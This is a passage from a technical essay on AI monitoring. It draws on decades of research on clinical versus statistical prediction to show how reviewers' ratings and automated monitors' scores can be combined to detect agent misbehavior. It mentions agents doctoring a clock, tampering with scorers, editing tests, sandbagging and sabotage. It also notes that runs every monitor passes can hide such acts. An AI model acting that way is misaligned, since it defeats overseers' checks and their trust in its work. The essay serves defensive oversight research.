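| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

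Random weights beat the judges on four tasks and tied on the fifth. They also beat the models of the judges on three. Equal weights beat both the judges and the models of the judges on all five.

A weighted sum changes little when its weights are somewhat wrong, provided their signs are right. The earlier reviewer, who worried too much about data theft, gave the three transcript cues weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 when the true weights were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. The reviewer's ratings correlated with the truth at 0.45. A model of the reviewer would reach 0.61, equal weights 0.69 and the true weights 0.73. Most of the possible improvement comes from applying the weights consistently rather than from finding the best ones.

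Equal weights work poorly if one cue is decisive, like the doctored clock in the MALT run. If only one of three uncorrelated cues is related to the truth, equal weights would have a G of just 0.58. A developer should handle decisive cues separately, for example with a rule that any tampering with the scorer triggers an alarm.

Human judgment still matters when the weights are random, because people chose the cues and knew which way each one pointed. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In his best example, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated how severe each patient's disease was overall. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features predicted survival. The findings that reviewers record from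 a transcript may likewise be more informative than their final score out of ten.

That regression used actual survival times. A developer who knows the truth for enough cases should likewise fit the weights to the truth instead of to the ratings. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need about 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights on new cases. The company that can pay for 500 ratings a week could therefore fit weights for around 25 cues. But the 500 cases would have to include planted or previously confirmed misbehavior, since a random sample would probably contain none.

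The form in which cues enter the model also matters. In one study, 43 bank loan officers used financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and models of them about 72%. Dawes cites this as the only published exception he knew of to the finding that models of judges outperform the judges themselves. But when Goldberg rescaled the ratios that had a few extreme values and reanalyzed the data, 72% of the models outperformed their officers. Counts in transcripts, such as the number of files an agent changed, can be just as skewed.

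### Results by field and expertise

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies in which judges received no feedback. Models of the judges were more accurate than the judges themselves on 42 of the 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07 in correlation. The gain was 0.00 in medicine, 0.02 in business, 0.11 in education and 0.14 in psychology.

The psychology figure comes largely from one small study. Eight students predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale and an exam, and the gains from modeling the students were as high as 0.73. The average gain for expert judges in psychology was 0.03. Fields may therefore differ less than their average gains do, and Kaufmann and Wittmann found no systematic difference between fields.

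Their evidence on expertise is contradictory. When they averaged the gains directly, novices gained more than experts (0.12 against 0.03). When they calculated the gain from average values of G, Re and achievement, using 44 of the tasks, experts gained more (0.13 against 0.02). Correcting for measurement error raised the second pair of figures to 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices. A developer therefore can't conclude from this work that expert reviewers are too good to be worth modeling.

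People matched or beat their models on some tasks. Weather forecasters and their models predicted temperature equally accurately, as expected, since the forecasters make few errors for a model to remove. Clinicians who estimated patients' IQ scores from inkblot tests beat their models by 0.14 to 0.17. Six polygraph interpreters judging who had committed a theft beat their models by 0.06. Six people judging 30 cases is weak evidence, but they may have seen something in the charts that the three or four listed cues didn't include.

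In all these studies, researchers knew the truth but withheld it from the model. Bootstrapping is more useful when outcome data do not exist, as when a developer deploys a new kind of agent and has labeled cases only from an older kind. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this problem in a preregistered experiment with 1,440 online participants in the United States. Each participant estimated the average high temperature in every month for three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere and one in the Southern Hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Half could first consult a model of the temperatures in a large American city of their choice.

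Hardy and colleagues then fitted a smooth yearly curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city and used the curve in place of the estimates. This reduced the average error by 0.75 °F for people who had worked alone and by 0.63 °F for those who had consulted a model. The benefit was largest for southern cities and unclear for American ones. Consulting a model helped more than fitting the curve, reducing the average error from 16.1 to 12.7 °F, and it helped most for American cities.

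The two methods therefore complemented each other, although the bootstrapping was very simple. The month was the only cue, and averaging each month's neighbors worked about as well as the fitted curve. The participants were not experts, and their adjustments to the model's figures made the estimates for American cities worse. But for southern cities, adjustments by the tenth of participants who knew the most about weather greatly reduced the error. If agent monitoring is similar, reviewers' corrections to a monitor will help most when the agents differ from those it was built for, but only if the reviewers understand the difference.

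### Classifiers and reward models

Many AI developers already use a modern form of judgmental bootstrapping. They train a classifier on transcripts that reviewers have labeled as misbehavior or harmless, then run it on transcripts that nobody has read. A probe trained on human labels works the same way, using the monitored model's activations as its cues.

A reward model, which developers use to train language models, is another example. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, s, and treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

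P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The model can then score millions of answers in place of the people whose choices it learned to predict.

Unlike Goldberg's models, these can learn combinations of cues, for instance that an edited test file means different things in different tasks. They can therefore capture some of the knowledge that a weighted sum would lose. Otherwise, they have the same strengths and weaknesses.

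Suppose reviewers mislabel a random 10% of cases, whether bad or harmless. If the true probability that a case is bad is p, the probability that a reviewer labels it bad is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A case with a higher p still has a higher chance of a "bad" label, so a classifier with enough data would rank the cases correctly despite the errors. Dawes similarly points out that random errors in the outcome of a regression are expected to shrink all the weights by the same factor. But the classifier can need a great deal of data, because at a base rate of 0.1%, about 99% of the "bad" labels would be wrong.

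More data does not help with errors that reviewers share. If none of them recognizes a doctored clock, every run with one gets a "harmless" label, and a larger training set only makes the classifier more confident in that label. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser, two specialists in psychological testing, that a model of judges with "common misconceptions" will weight the information as badly as they do. If reviewers mistake incompetence for dishonesty, the classifier would learn that error too.

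A classifier also can't use information that the reviewers had but its input lacks. For example, a reviewer might suspect sandbagging, look up the agent's scores on related tasks, and then give the run a high rating. If the classifier receives only the transcript, it cannot learn why this run got a 9 when a similar one got a 2. The difference looks like noise, and training averages it away. A developer could fix this case by adding the related scores to the input, but would have to know that the reviewer looked at them.

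### Language models as stand-ins for experts

Developers often ask a language model to judge without fitting it to reviewers' ratings, though the instructions may describe what reviewers look for. How well the model can replace the reviewers depends on the task. METR's monitors agreed well with human labels on reward hacking, where the evidence is often visible in the code.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a task with much less visible evidence. It measures how often a language model prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers, but the proposals are for AI safety research and the task doesn't involve detecting misbehavior. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored the proposals in each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence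 and with a score gap of at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the proposal pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They estimated that the researchers agreed with each other on 77%. For this estimate, they took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair, so the two scores being compared could come from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

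The samples are small, and each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models on general agent tests.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. Averaging repeated answers from the same model would not correct that weighting.

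The human labels also needed improvement. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for the confident preferences they held afterwards, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. A model fitted to the first round of scores would have had very little agreement to learn from.

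## Human ratings as inputs to a fixed rule

A model of a reviewer leaves out anything the reviewer notices that isn't on the list of cues. To keep that knowledge, a developer can have reviewers keep rating cases and use their ratings as evidence, which a formula combines with the monitor's score to produce a verdict.

### Collecting evidence and combining it

The case for this arrangement goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he compared two ways of turning evidence about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone considers the evidence, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, an explicit procedure, such as a formula or table, produces the conclusion.

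Both methods can use the same evidence, including people's judgments. An interviewer's rating of how anxious a patient seems can go into a formula as easily as a test score can. In a 1966 review, Jack Sawyer classified studies separately by how the evidence was collected and by how it was combined. Mechanical combination did better whether the evidence came from people or from tests, and it did best with both.

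Collecting evidence about a run is a separate job from deciding what the findings together imply. A reviewer who notes that an agent's report contradicts its test results is collecting evidence, and so is software that counts network calls.

Language models used as monitors don't fit neatly into this scheme. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe mechanical methods as producing precisely reproducible predictions. A language model that scores a transcript 6 out of 10 may score it 4 the next time, and nobody chose how much each piece of evidence counted toward either score. It seems safer to treat such a score as another input to the formula.

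### What 136 studies found

Meehl's book covered about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. After a statistical error in one study is corrected, the clinicians were not more accurate in any of them. In the earliest study, from 1928, the sociologist Burgess predicted how 3,000 Illinois parolees would fare by counting how many of 21 background factors were in each parolee's favor. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting success. They were much worse at predicting failure, which is closer to what a reviewer of transcripts has to do, and they left many cases undecided.

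By 1996, 136 studies had compared mechanical prediction with clinicians' judgment, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to military training. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a tie if the median difference between the two methods was smaller than 0.1 on a standardized scale, which is roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Mechanical prediction was more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and 64 were ties. In the full report, published in 2000, Grove and four other colleagues found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average.

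The eight studies that favored clinicians had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to extra information, since the clinicians in most of the 136 studies had all the evidence the formula used and more. Extra information is a plausible explanation in medicine. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, mention an intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients and taken their histories, and who predicted outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. A later version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave the hospital.

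Grove and Meehl would count ties between formulas and human judges in favor of formulas too, because formulas are cheaper. That argument doesn't apply when one of the formula's inputs is a human rating, because someone still has to read the transcript. A developer who pays for ratings anyway needs a formula that is more accurate than the reviewers, or at least more consistent.

Two other features of this research limit its usefulness to a developer. First, Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl's result requires a small set of possible outcomes and data that a machine can read. "Cheated or did not cheat" meets the first condition, but misbehavior that nobody has named yet does not. Second, none of the 136 studies tested a formula that had more information than the person. Monitors often do have more, since a probe uses activations that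 no reviewer can interpret and a language model can read millions of words. This should favor the formula.

### People as measuring instruments

Some of the most successful formulas in this literature used human impressions for almost all their inputs. In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Staff rated each patient on 30 points, from the duration of the illness to highly interpretive judgments about character, and the scale summed the ratings using weights based on earlier studies. The psychiatric staff also made an overall prognosis at a conference before treatment. In the results that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the conference for about 45%. The conference's figure is probably too high, because staff also judged the outcomes and may have remembered their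 own predictions.

In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, too, the pathologists' coded findings predicted survival but their overall ratings did not. According to Dawes and colleagues, the pathologists rated each biopsy on nine dimensions they considered relevant, and Einhorn tested his formulas on cases he had not used to build them. The formulas' correlations with survival were modest.

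Dawes compares picking out the right evidence to playing chess. A grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert, but knows which ones to look at. An experienced reviewer may likewise know which of an agent's 400 commands deserves a second look, without being especially good at deciding how much weight to give it relative to the other 399.

*In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) tested both halves of this argument. In the first study, prediction models built only from clinical speculation performed well against regression models. In the second, people's holistic predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their own smaller judgments. The first result suggests that when developers have too few confirmed cases to fit a regression, experienced reviewers' ideas about what matters may be a decent substitute.

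Splitting a judgment into parts doesn't guarantee that the parts are informative. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which interviewers rated prisoners on four scales, including the risk of future crime and "assaultive potential". None of the ratings predicted who would fail on parole within a year (the highest correlation was 0.06). A model using three facts from the prisoner's record had a correlation of 0.22. Among parolees who committed new crimes, the seriousness of the crimes correlated at 0.27 with the assaultive-potential rating and at 0.45 with any past heroin use.

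Unlike the pathologists, who described what was on a slide, the parole interviewers rated what they expected someone to do. Each of their four ratings was itself a prediction, which they had to make by combining the evidence in their heads.

### What a rating adds to a model

The lens model shows how much a reviewer's rating would improve a formula that already contains all the listed cues with the best possible weights.

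The formula explains a share Re² of the variance in the truth and leaves 1 − Re² unexplained. The part of a rating that is a weighted sum of the cues tells the formula nothing new. Only the remainder can help, and its correlation with the unexplained part of the truth is C. A regression that includes the remainder can therefore explain a share C² of the variance that was left over:

new R² = Re² + (1 − Re²)·C²

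Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks had an average Re of 0.79, so Re² is 0.624 and the unexplained share is 0.376. At their average C of 0.05, the rating adds 0.376 × 0.0025, or about 0.001. If C were 0.35, it would add 0.376 × 0.1225, or about 0.05. The table also includes an intermediate case from the same research and the figures for Goldberg's psychologists.

| Judges | Re | C | R² from the cues alone | Added by the rating |
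|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average task | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.624 | 0.001 |
| Average task, with the C of people who found their own cues | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.624 | 0.006 |
| Average task, with enough C to match a model of the judge | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.624 | 0.046 |
| Goldberg's psychologists, individually | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.212 | 0.005 |
| Goldberg's psychologists, as a panel | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.212 | 0.013 |

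The reviewer's accuracy does not appear in the formula. A reviewer who weighted the listed cues perfectly and consistently would reach an accuracy of 0.79 on the average task but add nothing. Another, with a G of 0.4, an Rs of 0.5 and a C of 0.35, would have an accuracy of only 0.34 but would add 0.046. A developer who chooses reviewers by how well they agree with the truth or, worse, with the monitor could easily hire the first reviewer and reject the second.

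Random inconsistency also lowers C, because it is part of the remainder. Averaging several reviewers' ratings removes some of that inconsistency, which is probably why the panel's ratings would add more than twice as much as one psychologist's.

Small gains are also hard to verify. To have an 80% chance of detecting a C of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 3,100 cases where the truth is known. A C of 0.35 would take only about 60. A few hundred cases are therefore enough to check whether reviewers have a lot to add, and if a test of that size detects nothing, the ratings are probably not very useful as inputs.

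### Isolating managers' intuition

Combining human judgment with a model produced a large gain in business forecasting. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five situations in which managers and simple statistical models had forecast the same thing. They defined a manager's intuition as the part of the manager's forecast that the model's variables could not account for, the remainder in the derivation above. They then tested whether combining the model and the manager predicted better than either alone.

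It did in all five situations. On cases held out from the fitting, the combination's R² was on average 0.09, or 16%, higher than that of the better source. This implies an R² of about 0.56 for the better source and 0.65 for the combination. By the formula above, the managers' C must have been roughly 0.45 or more, about nine times the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks.

The likely reason is that the managers had information that was not in the database. In most lens-model experiments, by contrast, the researchers give the judge a list of cues and put the same list into the regression. A transcript reviewer who reads only the text given to the monitor is like the judge in those experiments. Reviewers are more like the managers if they can also look up the agent's scores on related tasks or ask the engineer who set up the run.

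Blattberg and Hoch also examined a simple rule of thumb that gives 50% of the weight to the model and 50% to the manager. It suits cases where each source has a good deal of information that the other lacks. At a C of 0.05, giving half the weight to the person would mostly add noise.

### Cases that a monitor cannot tell apart

The formula for R² assumes a short list of cues and a linear model, so it doesn't directly apply to a monitor that reads whole transcripts. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) developed a more general test in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They sort cases into groups within which the algorithm's output barely helps predict the truth, then check whether human ratings still predict the truth within those groups. If they do, the raters are contributing information that the algorithm lacks.

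The test can cover a whole class of algorithms at once. A group counts as indistinguishable if, for every algorithm f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group

where X is the algorithm's input, Y is the truth on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is a small number. Suppose that Ŷ is a person's rating on the same scale. Fitting a straight line that predicts Y from Ŷ within the group reduces the average squared error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ÷ Var(Ŷ). The variance of anything between 0 and 1 is at most ¼, so the reduction is at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)². This leads to their main theorem, which holds in each group and for every algorithm in the class:

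error using the rating + 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of the algorithm + 2α

Where people's ratings have no relation to the truth, the fitted line is flat and the method ignores them.

Alur and colleagues applied this to 500 chest X-rays, some of which showed a collapsed lung. Three radiologists were about as accurate overall as eight leading algorithms. But all eight algorithms answered "collapsed" in 148 of the cases, so their answers could not separate the patients in this group who had the condition from those who did not. Going by the reported percentages, 106 of these patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly ruled it out for 18 of the 42 but also wrongly ruled it out for 17 of the 106.

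If this radiologist had overruled the algorithms, the number of correct answers would have risen from 106 to 107. The same opinion is more useful as an input. Without it, the chance that one of these patients has a collapsed lung is 72%. That chance rises to 79% if the radiologist agrees with the algorithms and falls to 49% if the radiologist disagrees. A hospital could use this difference to decide who needs another scan first.

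The "truth" in the example was a majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the three radiologists' apparent insight may be habits they share with their colleagues. A test on MALT's human labels would have the same problem.

### The emergency room study

A second application, in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), used real outcomes for 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. A doctor had to decide whether to admit each one. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a number from 0 to 23 calculated from nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. A patient counted as needing admission if they required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

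Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed admission. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, and they caught 99% of the patients who needed admission. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of those patients. From these figures, a hospital might conclude that the doctors' opinions add nothing.

To check, Alur and colleagues first compared patients with identical values on all nine facts, whom no algorithm restricted to those facts could tell apart. This is the strongest version of the test, but it split 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. They therefore built seven larger groups within which no small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions about the nine facts and the score) could do much to predict the outcome. Among 724 new patients, the doctors' decisions still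 correlated with the outcomes within these groups.

Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions reduced the average squared error only slightly, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which could be chance in a sample of this size. Their decisions helped mainly in one of the seven groups. A policy that consulted the doctors only for that group, and automated the other 86% of decisions, would have admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed it and 53.6% of those who did not, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for the doctors alone. In 1,000 such patients, the policy would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions but fail to admit about 10 more people who needed care. Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use, since guidelines require admitting at least 99% of patients who need it.

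A developer could run the same test on a monitor by collecting cases where the truth is known, grouping them by the monitor's score, and checking whether reviewers rate the bad cases higher than the harmless ones within each group. Runs that every available monitor passes are an important group to include. The run with the doctored clock belongs in that group if the other monitors also scored it near 0, and a reviewer who rated it 9 would add a lot of information that the monitors missed.

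The meaning of a positive result depends on how the developer grouped the runs. If reviewers can distinguish runs that one monitor scored the same, that monitor may just be poor, and a better prompt or more training could enable it to detect the same differences. If reviewers can distinguish runs that many different monitors scored alike, human ratings are harder to replace. Either way, the result applies only to the kinds of agents and tasks in the test, because the method assumes that new cases resemble the old ones.

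### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best objection to letting a formula decide. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, but a friend knows that he broke his leg this morning. Broken legs are too rare to be in the formula, but this one settles the matter, so the friend should overrule the prediction. A doctored clock is likewise too rare to be in the formula but decisive when it occurs.

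The argument is sound, but its practical importance depends on how often people who overrule a formula have such a fact. In a 1986 experiment, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which baseball players had won a Most Valuable Player award, and correctly told them that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Always choosing that candidate would have produced 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball scored below 14 and also below people who knew little, who reported using the rule more. By departing from the rule, the knowledgeable people lost more correct answers than they gained, even though some of them may have remembered who won.

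Dawes and colleagues also report that Goldberg found the same thing in 1968 with experts who diagnosed psychosis or neurosis from personality profiles. Although the experts received a simple rule that was right about 70% of the time, their judgments were still less valid than the rule. They saw only the profiles, so they could not have known an outside fact like a broken leg.

An anecdote from graduate admissions at Oregon is closer to Meehl's example. Dawes told his colleagues on the committee that a formula would now screen out weak applicants, but he secretly passed along anyone below the cutoff who had a special strength that grades and test scores did not reflect. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every such applicant, another above the cutoff had a comparable strength. Reviewers could similarly give too much weight to an agent's good excuse.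 An innocent explanation for an edited test file should lower suspicion only if such explanations are more common in harmless runs than in bad ones.

Overrides have worked better in economic forecasting. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared forecasts of the US economy with and without the forecasters' own adjustments to the model's output. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions. Forecasters can follow news that is not yet in a model's data, such as a strike or a new tax, so they probably have more good reasons to override the model than a psychologist finds in a personality profile.

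None of this research counts broken-leg cases separately, so it doesn't show how often people are right when they cite a specific, checkable fact. It does suggest that a general feeling that the formula is wrong is a poor reason to overrule it. For a yes-or-no verdict where false alarms and misses are equally bad, overrides help only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases that people override. If the formula is right 70% of the time, reviewers would have to pick out cases where it is wrong more than 50% of the time, compared with 30% overall.

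In monitoring, a missed act of misbehavior and a false alarm are rarely equally bad. If missing sabotage is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is worth raising whenever the chance of sabotage exceeds 1%. A reviewer then needs only weak evidence to raise an alarm, but must be at least 99% sure that the run is harmless to cancel one. A developer could reasonably let reviewers raise alarms freely and require a documented fact to cancel them.

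### What to ask reviewers for

Most of this evidence favors asking reviewers to rate components. In the studies of Wittman's scale and Einhorn's biopsies, and in the second study by Dana and Thomas, people's narrower judgments contained more information than their overall ones. The components should be things a reviewer can observe in the run, unlike the parole interviewers' forecasts. For example, "Did the agent change any file that the scorer uses?" is a better question than "How deceptive is this agent?"

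Software can do the counting, so reviewers are more useful for judgments that depend on context, such as whether the task gave the agent a good reason to edit a test, or whether its final report leaves out a failure that a reader would want to know about.

An overall suspicion score from 0 to 10 is still worth collecting, because it is the only way for a reviewer to register something that is not on the form. Dawes and colleagues recommend entering even such "gestalt judgments" into the formula as variables, to test whether they are valid. If the overall score only restates the components, it will add nothing to R² and the developer can drop it. If it has a high C, the developer should interview the reviewers to find out what they are noticing, and add that to the form.

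The form could have a third item where reviewers give any single fact that settles the case and cite the transcript line where it appears. If someone checks each claim and keeps a tally, then after a few dozen the developer would know how often its reviewers are right about such facts, and could set automatic alarms for the common ones. Reviewers' written comments may also be useful, because the theorem of Alur and colleagues extends to free text as long as a model can convert the text into a reasonably calibrated prediction.

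Such a form takes longer to fill in than a single score, so the company with 500 ratings a week might get only 300 or 400. The five components, the overall score and the monitor's output make seven inputs. By Dawes's estimate of 15 to 20 cases per input, the developer would need 105 to 140 cases with known answers before fitted weights beat equal ones.

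## How to compute a combined score

A combined score needs a rule for how much each rating should change it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, provides one if the developer knows how often the monitor and the reviewer each flag real misbehavior and how often each flags harmless cases.

### Adding evidence on the log-odds scale

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a case is misbehavior divided by the probability that it is not. If one case in 1,000 contains misbehavior, the odds before anyone looks are 1 to 999. A verdict changes the odds by a factor called its likelihood ratio:

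new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. If one case in 1,000 is real, the monitor's flag raises the odds to 16 to 999, a probability of 1.6%. A reviewer who flags 60% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 12.

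If the reviewer and the monitor both flag a case and their errors are conditionally independent, the two likelihood ratios multiply to 192. Conditional independence means that once we know whether a case is misbehavior, knowing one verdict doesn't help predict the other. The odds of misbehavior are then 192 to 999, a probability of about 16%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The starting log-odds are −6.91, the monitor's flag adds 2.77, and the reviewer's adds 2.49. The total, −1.65, corresponds to the same 16%. A weighted sum is therefore a natural form for a combined score, provided it adds log-odds.

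Averaging the probabilities would give a very different answer. The probability of misbehavior is 1.6% given only the monitor's flag and 1.2% given only the reviewer's, so the average is 1.4%, lower than with the monitor's flag alone. An average can never exceed its highest input, but two independent signs of misbehavior should make it more likely than either sign alone does.

### When both make the same mistakes

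The 16% depends heavily on the monitor and the reviewer making errors independently, which is doubtful when they read the same transcript. For example, both could easily mistake an agent's edit to a broken test for misbehavior.

Suppose the reviewer flags 60% of cases of misbehavior and 5% of harmless cases overall, but 70% and 40% among cases the monitor has flagged. In those cases, the reviewer's flag has a likelihood ratio of only 0.70 ÷ 0.40 = 1.75. The combined ratio falls from 192 to 16 × 1.75 = 28, and the probability of misbehavior falls from 16% to 2.7%.

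The table shows what would happen to 100,000 cases, of which 100 are real.

| Verdicts | Independent errors: real, harmless | Share real | Shared errors: real, harmless | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 48, 250 | 16% | 56, 1,998 | 2.7% |
| Only the monitor flags | 32, 4,745 | 0.67% | 24, 2,997 | 0.79% |
| Only the reviewer flags | 12, 4,745 | 0.25% | 4, 2,997 | 0.13% |
| Neither flags | 8, 90,160 | 0.009% | 16, 91,908 | 0.017% |

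A developer who wrongly assumed that the monitor's and the reviewer's errors were independent would expect about 330 of the 2,054 cases flagged by both to be real, but would find only 56. The developer would also be too confident in cases that neither flagged, because 16 real cases get past both judges instead of the expected 8. Testing the monitor and the reviewer separately would not reveal the problem, because each one's error rates are the same whether or not their errors are independent.

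The reviewer's false positive rate among flagged cases can be estimated by having the reviewer rate some of them, even without knowing which ones are real misbehavior. Nearly all of the 5,075 cases that the monitor flags are harmless, so the share that the reviewer also flags (40.5%) is almost the same as the reviewer's false positive rate among them (40%). About 200 ratings would measure this share to within seven percentage points. The true positive rate among flagged cases is much harder to measure, because 200 flagged cases would include only about three real ones. But it can't exceed 100%, so the reviewer's likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.40 = 2.5. A case that both the monitor and the reviewer flag therefore has at most a 3.9% chance of being real, however good the reviewer is at recognizing real misbehavior.

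There is also a formula for discounting overlapping evidence. *Tell Me Why* (2025) derives it for n judges whose log likelihood ratios are normally distributed, equally strong, and correlated at ρ once the truth is known:

log-odds = starting log-odds + (sum of the log likelihood ratios) ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Every judge counts in full when ρ is 0, and all of them together count as one judge when ρ is 1. In the example, the two judges' verdicts correlate at about 0.4 among both real and harmless cases. Dividing the combined evidence of 5.26 by 1.4 gives 3.76, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 43 and a probability of 4.1%. The formula is only a rough guide here, because yes-or-no verdicts are not normally distributed and the two judges are not equally strong, but 4.1% is much closer to 2.7% than the uncorrected 16% is.

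### The limit on adding reviewers

The same discount applies when a developer pays for more reviewers. Suppose n reviewers each make an estimate, and their errors have the same variance, σ², and correlate at ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ²·(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With k independent reviewers it would be σ² ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the group is worth:

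k = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) give this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and call the upper bounds it implies "remarkably low". As n grows, k approaches 1 ÷ ρ but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.4, two reviewers count as 1.4 independent reviewers, five as 1.9 and ten as 2.2, and the limit is 2.5. If the company with 500 ratings a week had five reviewers rate each of 100 cases, it would leave unrated 400 cases that it could have rated once each, and would learn less than twice as much about the other 100 as it would from one rating each.

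Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it seems when judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that when nine language models all agreed on how two sentences were related, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

Human experts can also be very similar. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations between experts' opinions of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. These figures can't go straight into the formula for k, because good experts agree partly through being right. They do fit a formula that Robin Hogarth published in 1978, in which r is one judge's average correlation with the truth and ρ is the correlation between the judges' opinions:

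accuracy of the average = r·√n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the average accuracy (r) of people without practice is 0.44. From that starting point, if judges' opinions correlate at 0.78, as in medicine, a second judge raises accuracy to 0.47, and an unlimited panel would reach only 0.50. If their opinions correlate at 0.4, two judges reach 0.53 and an unlimited panel would reach 0.70.

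In Broomell and Budescu's model, judges' opinions correlate more when the cues they rely on correlate, when there are more cues, and when the judges weight them alike. Random noise lowers the correlation, so a developer would do better to find reviewers who know different things than to look only for reviewers who disagree, some of whom may be erratic. Training everyone to weight the cues identically has the drawback of making their opinions more correlated. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, argues for training that leaves experts' opinions relatively independent.

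### Fitting the weights

A developer with enough confirmed cases doesn't need to estimate any of these correlations. Logistic regression can find the weights directly. With m and r equal to 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, the model is

log-odds of misbehavior = b₀ + b₁·m + b₂·r

The software finds the three b's that make the known answers as probable as possible. If the errors in the example were independent, the weights would be 4.33 for the monitor and 3.35 for the reviewer. These are larger than 2.77 and 2.49 because they measure the difference between a flag and a verdict of "harmless", and a "harmless" verdict is itself evidence. With the shared errors, the monitor's weight falls to 3.65 and the reviewer's to 1.36. The model's probability for a double flag is then 2.8%, which is almost exactly right.

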